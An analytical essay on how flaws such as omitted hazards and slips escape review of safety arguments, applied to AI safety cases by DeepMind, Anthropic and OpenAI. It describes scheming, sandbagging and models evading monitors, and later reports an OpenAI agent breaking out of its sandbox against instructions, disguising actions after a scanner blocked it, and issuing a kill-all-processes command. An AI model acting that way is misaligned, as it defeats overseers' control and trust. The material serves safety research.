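The most direct evidence comes from psychology. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people different versions of a tree for a car that fails to start. People were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out, and they judged a problem more important when it was presented as two branches instead of one. A reviewer who starts from the fault tree in a safety argument may therefore miss what it leaves out and adopt its writers' sense of which hazards matter.

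Even engineers who use systematic methods to search for hazards in a chemical plant can disagree about its risks. Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE had seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They had the same documents, visited the site together and agreed on common assumptions. Even so, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports large differences in their estimates of how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be.

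The teams that ranked accidents by probability mostly agreed on the order, even when their frequency estimates were far apart. But a deterministic approach, which considers how bad an accident would be but not its probability, could produce a completely different ranking. An author and a reviewer who use the same approach may therefore agree because of the approach rather than because of the facts about the plant.

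Lauridsen and colleagues trace part of the spread to the analysts' choices, such as which failure database to use and where to draw the boundary of the analysis. They also cite an earlier system reliability benchmark in which each team's stated range of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams, so a team's error range is a poor guide to what a different team would conclude.

The ASSURANCE project shows how much judgement goes into a risk analysis, but it can't show how many hazards all seven teams missed, because nobody knew the plant's true risk. Some omissions would have been common to every team, because the project excluded a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. A hazard missing from the shared documents would also have been hard for any team to find.

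Shared omissions also limit what extra reviewers can add. Suppose that each reviewer catches 30% of omitted hazards, independently of the others. Three reviewers would then reduce the chance of an omission from 5% to 5% × 0.7³, or about 1.7%. Now suppose instead that people with the authors' training can't see half of the omissions at all, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the other half. One reviewer still catches 30% overall, so after one review the two cases look identical. After three reviews, the chance of an omission is

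2.5% + 2.5% × 0.4³ ≈ 2.7%

and it never falls below 2.5%, however many similar reviewers the authors invite. An outsider can lower that floor by bringing a different list of hazards, which is one thing to look for in any external review, including the review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

Even with fully independent reviewers, omissions take many more reviews to remove than slips. If each review catches 95% of slips, two reviews are enough to cut the chance of a slip to a hundredth of its starting value. The same reduction for omissions takes 13 reviews if each catches 30% of them.

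### How much two careful readers find

In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues studied how common bad reasoning is in real safety cases. They found eight published safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge could follow. One was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another was for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and the third was a preliminary argument that the whole of Europe's shared airspace is safe. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

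| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste storage | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The reviewers agreed on 45 fallacies in total, but only 8 of these had been spotted by both reviewers. The aircraft case inflates this overlap because it repeats one faulty inference many times. Reviewer A marked only the first few instances, while reviewer B marked them all. If that inference counts once, the case contains 15 different fallacies, only one of which both reviewers found.

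The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies neither reviewer found, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A found 4 of the 8 fallacies that reviewer B found, which suggests that A catches about half. A found 10 in all, so there may have been about 20, six more than the agreed total. This assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. If some were too subtle for either reviewer, the true number is higher, and the overlap would not reveal this.

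The study is too small to show whether omissions are harder to spot than other fallacies. The two reviewers recorded five cases of omitted key evidence, each noticed by only one of them. But both noticed that the whole-airspace arguments ignored interactions between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft to the next. A reader could spot that gap from the argument itself, because dividing the airspace into regions makes it natural to ask what happens at the borders, whereas a report about relief valves doesn't prompt a reader to think of corrosion in the same way.

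"Omitted key evidence" also covers more than omitted hazards. In the waste case, a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse. The reviewers objected that the argument should have named some of the scenarios the panel rejected and explained why it rejected them. Later readers can't reconsider a dismissed hazard if the document doesn't mention it.

The results have other limits. The researchers judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and they used two reviewers to find more fallacies rather than to measure agreement. For the two airspace cases, they read only the parts drawn as diagrams, which filled nine pages in one case and two in the other. Reviewer A also knew more about logic than reviewer B. Two experts in air traffic control might have found very different flaws.

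#### A list of 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues then combined what they had seen with five general lists of fallacies. They left out emotional appeals and deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments don't contain them, and ended up with 33 fallacies in eight groups:

- circular reasoning
- diversionary arguments, such as irrelevant premises
- fallacious appeals, for example to common practice
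- mathematical fallacies, such as samples that are too small
- unsupported assertions
- anecdotal arguments, which hold in some circumstances but may not hold in general
- omission of key evidence, including ignored interactions between parts
- linguistic fallacies, such as ambiguity

Most of these are invalid inferences under the five questions. The list has no separate entry for a wrong sum. Its closest entry to an omitted hazard is "arguing from ignorance", and the example is a report that claims to have identified every credible hazard because there is no evidence of any others. The same claim would be acceptable if the report cited a sufficiently exhaustive search. A reviewer who uses the list will therefore ask to see the search, but the list won't help them think of corrosion. The researchers planned controlled trials to test whether the list makes reviewers more accurate.

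Software may eventually take over some of this checking. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose translating each claim into formal logic so that a program can search for circular arguments and similar faults. If an argument concludes that a system is safe because its parts are safe, the program would look for a claim that the parts don't interact. It could report that this claim is missing, but an engineer would have to check whether it is true. Tools like this would improve the detection of invalid inferences much more than the detection of omissions, so omissions would make up an even larger share of the flaws that get past review.

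### What survives when a computer checks the reasoning

Some software already undergoes a very strict form of this kind of checking, in which developers write a specification of what the program must do and a computer checks a proof that the program does it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several machines that keep copies of the same data, and must keep those copies consistent when a machine crashes or a message goes missing.

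The researchers read the code and tested the programs, and found 16 bugs. None of them was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, even though the team looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search. The bugs were all in the parts around the proofs:

- 11 were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the program to the network and the disk.
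- 2 were in specifications, including one in a test of whether the data stayed consistent.
- 3 were in the tools that run the verification.

The shim-layer bugs came from false premises, because the verified code relied on properties that the layer beneath it didn't have. Verdi's server, for instance, assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and could crash when only part of one arrived. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data. The proofs were valid in both cases, so checking them again would not have revealed the bugs.

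One of the specification bugs was an omission. Users of a system like IronFleet generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the request arrives twice. IronFleet had code to ensure this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because they didn't think the property they had promised included exactly-once execution. Reviewers of a safety case can similarly disagree about whether the argument was supposed to cover a missing hazard.

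A bug in one of IronFleet's tools meant that if the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool could report that verification had succeeded, even for code that contained an obvious falsehood. The researchers discovered the bug when a separate packaging mistake made that program crash. A catch rate of 95% for slips, or 100% for invalid inferences, applies only if the check ran.

Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in practical use. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in protocols. They caution against comparing bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. The verified programs were research prototypes, and the search concentrated on their code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the location of the bugs suggests that strict checking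 removed the errors it covered. Most of the remaining bugs were wrong assumptions about things outside the proof.

Such assumptions can be tested. The researchers built tests for the borders between verified and unverified code, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after studying those same bugs, so the success rate on new ones would probably be lower.

#### Specifications in industrial accidents

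Flaws in a specification can easily get past review outside computer science too, because engineers often review a design by checking it against its specification. If the specification for a pressure vessel omits corrosion resistance, a vessel that corrodes can still meet it.

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a guide to why industrial control systems fail, based on real incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the main cause of each of the 34 incidents by the stage at which it arose:

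| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

These stages don't match the five kinds of flaw exactly. An inadequate specification might omit a hazard, but it might also contain a false statement about the equipment. Changes after commissioning are closer to wrong scope, since the original assessment covered the system as it was before the changes. Still, the figures suggest that a review that only checks whether engineers built the system as specified would miss the most common source of trouble.

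The evidence is thin, however. The 44% is only 15 of 34 incidents. HSE didn't update the analysis after the first edition in 1995. It chose incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so subtle flaws may be under-represented. Like other accident records, the study also leaves out inadequate specifications that reviewers corrected in time or that did no harm.

### Why general error rates mostly count slips

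A reviewer who needs a starting figure for P(F) may use published error rates, such as those Ord and colleagues collected in 2008. Besides the retraction rate, these include 88% for spreadsheets and 11% for statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, where most of the errors came from rounding or copying. The collection also covers drug doses. In several studies of hospital drug charts, 1.2% to 31% of entries contained an error, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those errors were wrong doses, which implies a wrong dose in 1% to 2% of entries.

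These figures are old, and none of them comes from safety arguments. Ord and colleagues said no reliable statistics existed on calculation errors in risk assessments. The spreadsheet error rate is also per spreadsheet, which may contain thousands of cells, whereas the dosing error rate is per dose.

The doses, statistics and spreadsheets are easy to study because an auditor can work out the right answer. An auditor can check a nurse's entry against the prescription, and a reader can recompute a published statistic from other numbers in the paper. Nobody can audit a hazard list that way, because there is no complete list to compare it with. The flaws that are easiest to count are therefore also the easiest to correct, and a collection of error rates will mostly describe slips.

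Retractions include more serious flaws, but only those that somebody has noticed. One study attributed 62% of the retractions between 1982 and 2002 to honest error. The retraction rate probably understates omissions most, because they can go unnoticed for a long time even among experts, as the gap in RHIC's safety argument did. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that humans have 48 chromosomes instead of 46, although anyone with a good microscope could have recounted them.

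A reviewer who applies either of these rates to omissions could therefore underestimate or overestimate how common they are. The retraction rate is almost certainly too low. The spreadsheet rate may be too high for serious omissions because it includes many trivial mistakes, and it doesn't measure missing hazards.

The flawed statistics in the *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers had already passed peer review. Ordinary reviewers evidently don't recalculate everything, so a catch rate of 95% for slips is realistic only if somebody has the job of repeating the calculations. If review caught just 20% of slips in the invented example, the chance of one remaining after review would be 4%, compared with 3.5% for an omitted hazard, and slips would be the most common flaw left. With the vessel's conditional risks, they would still contribute only about 0.2% of the remaining risk.

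Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reproduce the calculations, checking whether independent theories and models predict the same risk, and dividing the experts into a "blue" team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show the danger is real. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That is believable for slips, which two careful recalculations might be enough to catch. For omissions, it would require a red team that can see what the authors can't, and a team that starts by reading the authors' list of hazards is less likely to do so.

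## Finding each kind of flaw in an AI safety case

Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit safety case about scheming, which means an AI model covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) and concluded that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

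Theirs is an inability argument with two branches:

- **What scheming requires.** To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Its stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans, so that it could act without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using them to pursue a goal, and looking for more.
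- **What the model lacks.** Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both abilities.

Write H for "the model causes severe harm by scheming", S for "the model has enough stealth" and W for "the model has enough situational awareness". The argument is then

H requires S and W; the model lacks S or lacks W; therefore H cannot happen.

This reasoning is valid. Lacking either ability would be enough to prevent the harm, just as either relief valve would be enough on the pressure vessel. But the two safeguards also share weaknesses, as the valves did. Neither helps if a model can do severe harm without stealth or awareness, and the evidence for both comes from the same type of test.

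Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

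The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They held the argument to the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it only as research. They also criticized it for breaking the rules of Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped develop and that DeepMind had not promised to follow. Those complaints matter less here than the gaps the reviewers found in the reasoning.

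Their detailed list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind generally thought the doubts it had identified were important but that the case would still hold in the near future. The external reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

### What the case covers, and for how long

DeepMind wrote its safety case for "internal deployment", but the external reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud business. They also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or included the tools, memory and other software that let it act as an agent. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold of a single incident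 that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

The period the case covers is similarly vague. The case extends to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but DeepMind named no measurable change that would end that period sooner. Developers are also working to give their models some of the abilities that, according to the case, this model lacks. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and so do planning and understanding other people's beliefs, which stealth depends on.

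Under the five questions, these gaps become flaws of scope only when somebody uses the safety case outside its limits. If those limits are vague, that mistake is easy to make and hard to notice.

The protection left after such a mistake depends on which boundary Google crosses. If Google used the model more widely than DeepMind had assumed, the test results would still describe the same model, but the staff overseeing it might be less careful. If Google applied the case to a more capable successor, both inabilities could disappear together. That would leave only the controls around the model, which DeepMind did not describe in detail.

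### Routes to harm that the argument leaves out

DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from the developer's. The argument underneath covers only scheming. DeepMind did consider three ways a scheming model might do damage, by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. The external reviewers drew up a wider list, including three scenarios that start with an employee's mistake:

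- A safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, but has accidentally left it with privileged credentials and open internet access. The agent sends credentials outside the company and establishes itself there.
- An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a cloud service. A colleague approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely, and customers such as hospitals and airlines later lose service.
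- A security engineer rushes out a patch written by an AI tool. The patch passes its tests but introduces a weakness that attackers find and use.

Stealth and situational awareness would help in each scenario, but the reviewers judged that none of the three requires them. So the harm could happen even if the test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are entirely accurate.

Other routes develop more slowly. A model that helps write monitoring software could weaken it slightly, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later. Staff could also hand over so much work to the model that they no longer understood their own systems, which would be dangerous even if the model had no hidden aims.

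As worded, the top-level claim covers a misaligned model that does damage without hiding anything, so the missing routes to harm are omitted hazards. If DeepMind meant the claim to cover only harm from scheming, those routes belong in other safety cases. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, DeepMind was relying on oversight to block the missing routes but had not argued separately that it would work against each one.

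If this doubt is correct, the model's lack of stealth and awareness offers no protection on those routes. The remaining barriers are ordinary ones, such as limits on an agent's permissions, code review and the ability to reverse a bad change. They stop many mistakes every day, so even then the chance of catastrophe is well below 100%. The reviewers called the three scenarios moderately plausible unless the company added further defences. They reached this judgement partly by brainstorming, and nobody has measured how often such events happen or how often the barriers fail.

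The longer list is probably the outsiders' most useful contribution, since several of them came from safety engineering and knew how other industries search for hazards. However, they read DeepMind's argument before drawing up their list, so they may have missed some of the same things DeepMind did.

### The premise that human oversight prevents severe harm

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need top human-level stealth because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm without it. The external reviewers found three assumptions in this comparison:

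1. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop employees from causing severe harm, except perhaps the most skilled.
2. Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee people.
3. AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the paper. They challenged the first assumption with two historical cases.

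In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in the United Kingdom alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the damage came from access to a powerful system and from ordinary controls that didn't work, without anyone needing to hide anything.

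Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample than the reviewers suggest, because it lost less than half of the $1 billion they set as the threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike exceeds that threshold. But both were accidents, and DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. A defender could say that oversight is designed to catch people who mean harm, and is better at that than at catching accidents. But a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike shows that one such change can cause severe harm. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost billions of euros after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. He deceived his supervisors deliberately, although one could argue that he was exceptionally skilled at deception.

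DeepMind itself had raised several doubts about the second and third assumptions. AI agents may act faster than people can respond, have more opportunities to do harm, or write more code than anyone can review properly. A company might also weaken its oversight to save money. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

If the premise is false, a model could do severe harm with less stealth than DeepMind assumed. A poor score on the stealth tests would then be less reassuring, but the model might still lack the situational awareness to form and carry out a plan. The upper limit on the risk would depend on how well that inability protected people.

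The second barrier also has a weakness, because the system around the model can supply some of the awareness the model lacks, for instance through instructions that describe where it is running or a memory that builds up over many sessions. The system can also supply some stealth if it lets an agent break a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. The external reviewers therefore recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities, not just one.

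### From failed tests to missing abilities

DeepMind couldn't test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would get away with sabotaging the company, so it used proxy tests, which are artificial tasks meant to require the same abilities. The model did poorly on the most relevant tests, and DeepMind inferred that it lacked those abilities.

The external reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided real evidence. In one, the model has to hide what it did after doing something subversive. In the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. A third test involves breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, but a model could fail it because it plans badly. The remaining two have more to do with persuasion or gaps in oversight than with stealth.

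The reviewers counted the 11 tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

They judged each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

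| Claim | How strongly the results support it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderately |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderately |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
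| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weakly |

The support is weaker for claims about what the model can do than for claims about how it scored. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails an awareness test 96% of the time. A model with awareness fails it 60% of the time, because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by

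0.96 / 0.60 = 1.6

If all 11 tests were independent, 11 failures would multiply the odds by 1.6¹¹, or about 176. If the tests amounted to only three independent ones, the factor would be 1.6³, or about 4. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the tests repeat each other. The reviewers gave no such figures because they thought the inputs would be too subjective.

#### Deliberate underperformance

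A model may also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model has the ability but always hides it, its chance of failing is 100%. In the example, each failure would then multiply the odds by 0.96 / 1, so it would provide no evidence that the ability was missing. More tests wouldn't help, since the model could fail them all.

This problem is worst for the abilities DeepMind was testing, situational awareness and stealth, because a model needs some of both to recognise a test and hide that it is underperforming. A reviewer who assumes that the model isn't sandbagging is therefore assuming part of what the tests are supposed to show.

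DeepMind listed sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among its doubts and accepted that failed tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. The external reviewers objected that DeepMind did nothing further to rule sandbagging out. It could, for example, have used training or prompts to draw out hidden abilities, or examined the model's internal workings. The reviewers' doubt is an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one, because they didn't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had sandbagged.

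If the doubt is justified, DeepMind loses its evidence that the model lacks both abilities at once, so this flaw is more like the blocked inlet pipe than the single bad valve. The model might still be as limited as it looked, and then the actual risk would be the same. If it wasn't, human oversight would be the only protection left, and the argument for that oversight relied on the comparison with employees.

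### Were there any calculation errors?

The external reviewers reported no calculation errors, but they don't describe rerunning the tests or recomputing the scores, so their review isn't strong evidence that the calculations were right. Other people could run these checks, since DeepMind released its tests publicly.

The reviewers did object to some of the numbers. DeepMind had compared the model with only a few people, whose results varied a lot, and had set the pass mark for situational awareness somewhat arbitrarily. It acknowledged both problems. These are weak premises, or weak support for an inference. They aren't calculation errors under the test from the pressure vessel example, because a second analyst who used the same people and the same pass mark would get the same answer.

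An ordinary slip, such as a wrongly recorded score, would probably affect a single test, leaving the other tests and the evidence about the other ability intact. A bug in software shared by all the tests could do more damage, and an AI system could cause one. The reviewers point out that a model working inside the company might be able to alter the testing code. The chance of an ordinary slip doesn't depend on how dangerous the system is, but a bug caused by the model would be most likely when the model was both misaligned and capable.

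### A robotics company reuses the case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried out DeepMind's case on an invented company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four team members played the company's safety experts and decision-maker over 12 weeks.

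Engineers often reuse safety cases like this. A manufacturer that buys a component can build the supplier's safety case into its own as long as the two sets of conditions match, but in this instance they didn't.

| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal use at Google DeepMind or Google | Writing code for robots that work beside people |
| Harm to avoid | "Severe harm", which DeepMind did not define | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
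| Period | The near future, including immediate successors within four months | Three months, with new checks after any update |
| Oversight | Assumed to be at least as good as for human employees | The company has to design it and show that it works |

RobotCorp's financial limit is a hundred times stricter than the external reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Even a flawless version of DeepMind's argument would not address an accident that cost $50 million or killed one worker.

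The oversight row matters most. DeepMind could make assumptions about how closely its own staff would watch the model, but a customer who buys the model won't have those staff. The RobotCorp study therefore concludes that DeepMind's argument was really a control argument, which relies on safeguards around a system as well as the system's own limits. The external reviewers had noticed the same confusion on their first reading but hadn't pursued it. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the agreement between the papers isn't independent confirmation.

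The team withdrew the assumption that oversight works equally well on people and AI agents, and designed new controls:

- The company would block any code that didn't match an approved requirement.
- Several different tools would check the code in an environment that the agent couldn't alter.
- Another tool would look for harmful behaviour spread across several changes that each seemed harmless.
- Two people would review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation.
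- Physical limits on the robots would prevent injuries even if bad code got through.

Any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions would suspend the agent's right to add code until new checks succeeded. This turns a vague period of validity into a rule someone can follow. It doesn't cover robots already in use, which would keep running the old code after the three months ended.

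Most of these controls have only been proposed, and the team had no evidence of how well they would work. It eventually changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further development of the controls. That seems the right response to an argument with the wrong scope, and a company that simply filed DeepMind's paper as evidence could easily have missed it.

The draft also has a small problem in how it adds up risk. Its target is a total risk below 1 in 10,000, including 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the company's other systems, but the draft gives the full 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code. The team says it hasn't yet set these shares, so this is unfinished work rather than a mistake. If the other systems added the same amount again, the permitted total would rise by a quarter, to 1 in 8,000, which is trivial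 compared with the uncertainty about whether the controls work at all.

The RobotCorp team looked for missing hazards by comparing its case with official British guidance on employees who betray their organisations. The team found it had overlooked the possibility that an agent might manipulate staff or help a malicious employee become more skilled. It had missed these hazards despite weeks of discussion, which illustrates how much a list from another field can add.

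### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The AI developer Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its own models might carry out sabotage. METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports with much better access than DeepMind's reviewers had, including unredacted text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the first report that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and specified which future models the assessment would cover. Even with this access, METR's reviewers had to trust that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith.

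In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the public version from February, and the other covered a revised draft that METR received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but called for more analysis in places.

According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR generally agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but had two main concerns. It worried that Anthropic's tests of the model's aims might be weaker than they seemed because the model could recognise a test, and that the model might have misbehaved in ways nobody had detected.

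A model that behaves well because it recognises a test creates the same problem as sandbagging. The result looks reassuring whether or not the model is safe, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A reviewer who accepts this can still think the risk is low for other reasons, such as a belief that the model isn't capable enough to do great damage.

METR also reviewed a separate argument by Anthropic, about the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) contains examples of three kinds of flaw or potential flaw:

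- **Omitted hazard.** Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it.
- **Doubtful evidence.** Anthropic had relied on a survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. A premise based on the answers could therefore be false.
- **Scope.** The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

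If the omission is real, evidence that full automation is far off would give little reassurance, because the danger could arrive earlier. The limit on scope is less of a problem because METR stated it openly, so readers can see that the newer model needs its own argument.

### Which hazards should an AI safety case cover?

The omissions in these cases may reflect a wider problem with how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea from safety engineering but left out much of the work that normally comes first. In older industries, engineers start by defining the system, identifying its hazards and assessing the risk of each. They then keep a log of the hazards and what they did about them, and the safety case draws on that log.

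AI researchers have not agreed on which hazards belong in the log. Many consider only catastrophes, which one influential source defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Others include a model's ability to help somebody create weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

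Small harms can show that a barrier is failing, so they matter even to a reader who cares only about catastrophes. If a badly specified goal causes minor trouble in thousands of conversations, those conversations provide evidence about how often the problem arises and who notices it. If a developer leaves such cases out of its hazard log, the people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe may never see that evidence.

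Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A case that covers only the finished model can miss hazards introduced during training and chances to remove them.

Their proposed alternative covers development, release and later monitoring, but their example considers only two hazards: a model that hides its real aims and a model that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That is fair for an illustration, but the example's top-level goal is that the system has no catastrophic impact, and controlling two hazards can't establish that.

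### Why the gap between the kinds is wider for AI

Most AI safety cases contain few calculations. Feakins and colleagues note that the great majority of the analysis is qualitative, and DeepMind's case has no long chain of probabilities in which a lost zero could go unnoticed. This leaves fewer places for a slip, and each slip usually affects less of the argument. But a case that doesn't state a risk has no margin either. Putting a number on confidence in such a case is possible but creates other problems.

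The risk from omitted hazards is harder to bound for AI than in older industries. For a pressure vessel, the record of similar vessels gives an estimate of that risk, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that can plan and act by themselves. Scheming is only one of several routes to harm. Reviewers easily found others within three months of part-time work, which suggests that there are more.

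The AI system also changes in ways that undermine the argument. AI developers work hard to improve planning, awareness and independence, whereas nobody at a chemical plant tries to make the liquid stickier. Each improvement can weaken several barriers at once. A more capable model might be better at evading its monitors, recognising tests and writing the code that its overseers depend on. The RobotCorp study gives reason to doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

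The same flaw can become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if nobody changes the document. Suppose a safety case omits the chance that an agent escapes from a misconfigured sandbox. The omission is harmless if the model can barely use a computer, but if the model can find and exploit security weaknesses, the only barrier left may be how quickly somebody notices. A miscopied test score does not become more dangerous in this way unless someone relies on it to decide what the stronger model is allowed to do. If a developer's past omissions did no harm, the reason may be that its models were weaker.

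## What followed when assumptions about AI testing and training failed

In 2026 a new OpenAI model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept looking for a way out when a sandbox blocked it. Earlier models had been too limited to pose this hazard, and when blocked they stopped and went back to the user. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered the new behaviour, and the company discovered it only after some staff had started using the model.

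### A model more persistent than its tests

In one case OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark for training small language models, and told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post them on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised what it was doing after a security scanner blocked its first attempt.

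OpenAI seems to have reasoned that limited use inside the company was acceptable because the model had passed its tests. The flaw is an omitted hazard, because OpenAI had not tested what the model would do after being blocked for an hour. It resembles a wrong-scope flaw, since OpenAI concedes that tests intended for models with shorter tasks may miss such failures. But OpenAI was assessing the new model itself, and its list of possible failures was incomplete.

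The harm was slight. Other people had seen the GitHub submission before OpenAI closed it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. OpenAI had given few people access and was watching what the model did, so it could pause access, turn the failures into new tests and add a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated the missed actions as low in severity. One of them was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out.

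OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its investigators linked other OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. Both findings can be true because the first covered only one monitored deployment, and the break-in came from tests that the company's reasoning monitors didn't cover.

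### OpenAI's isolated test environment

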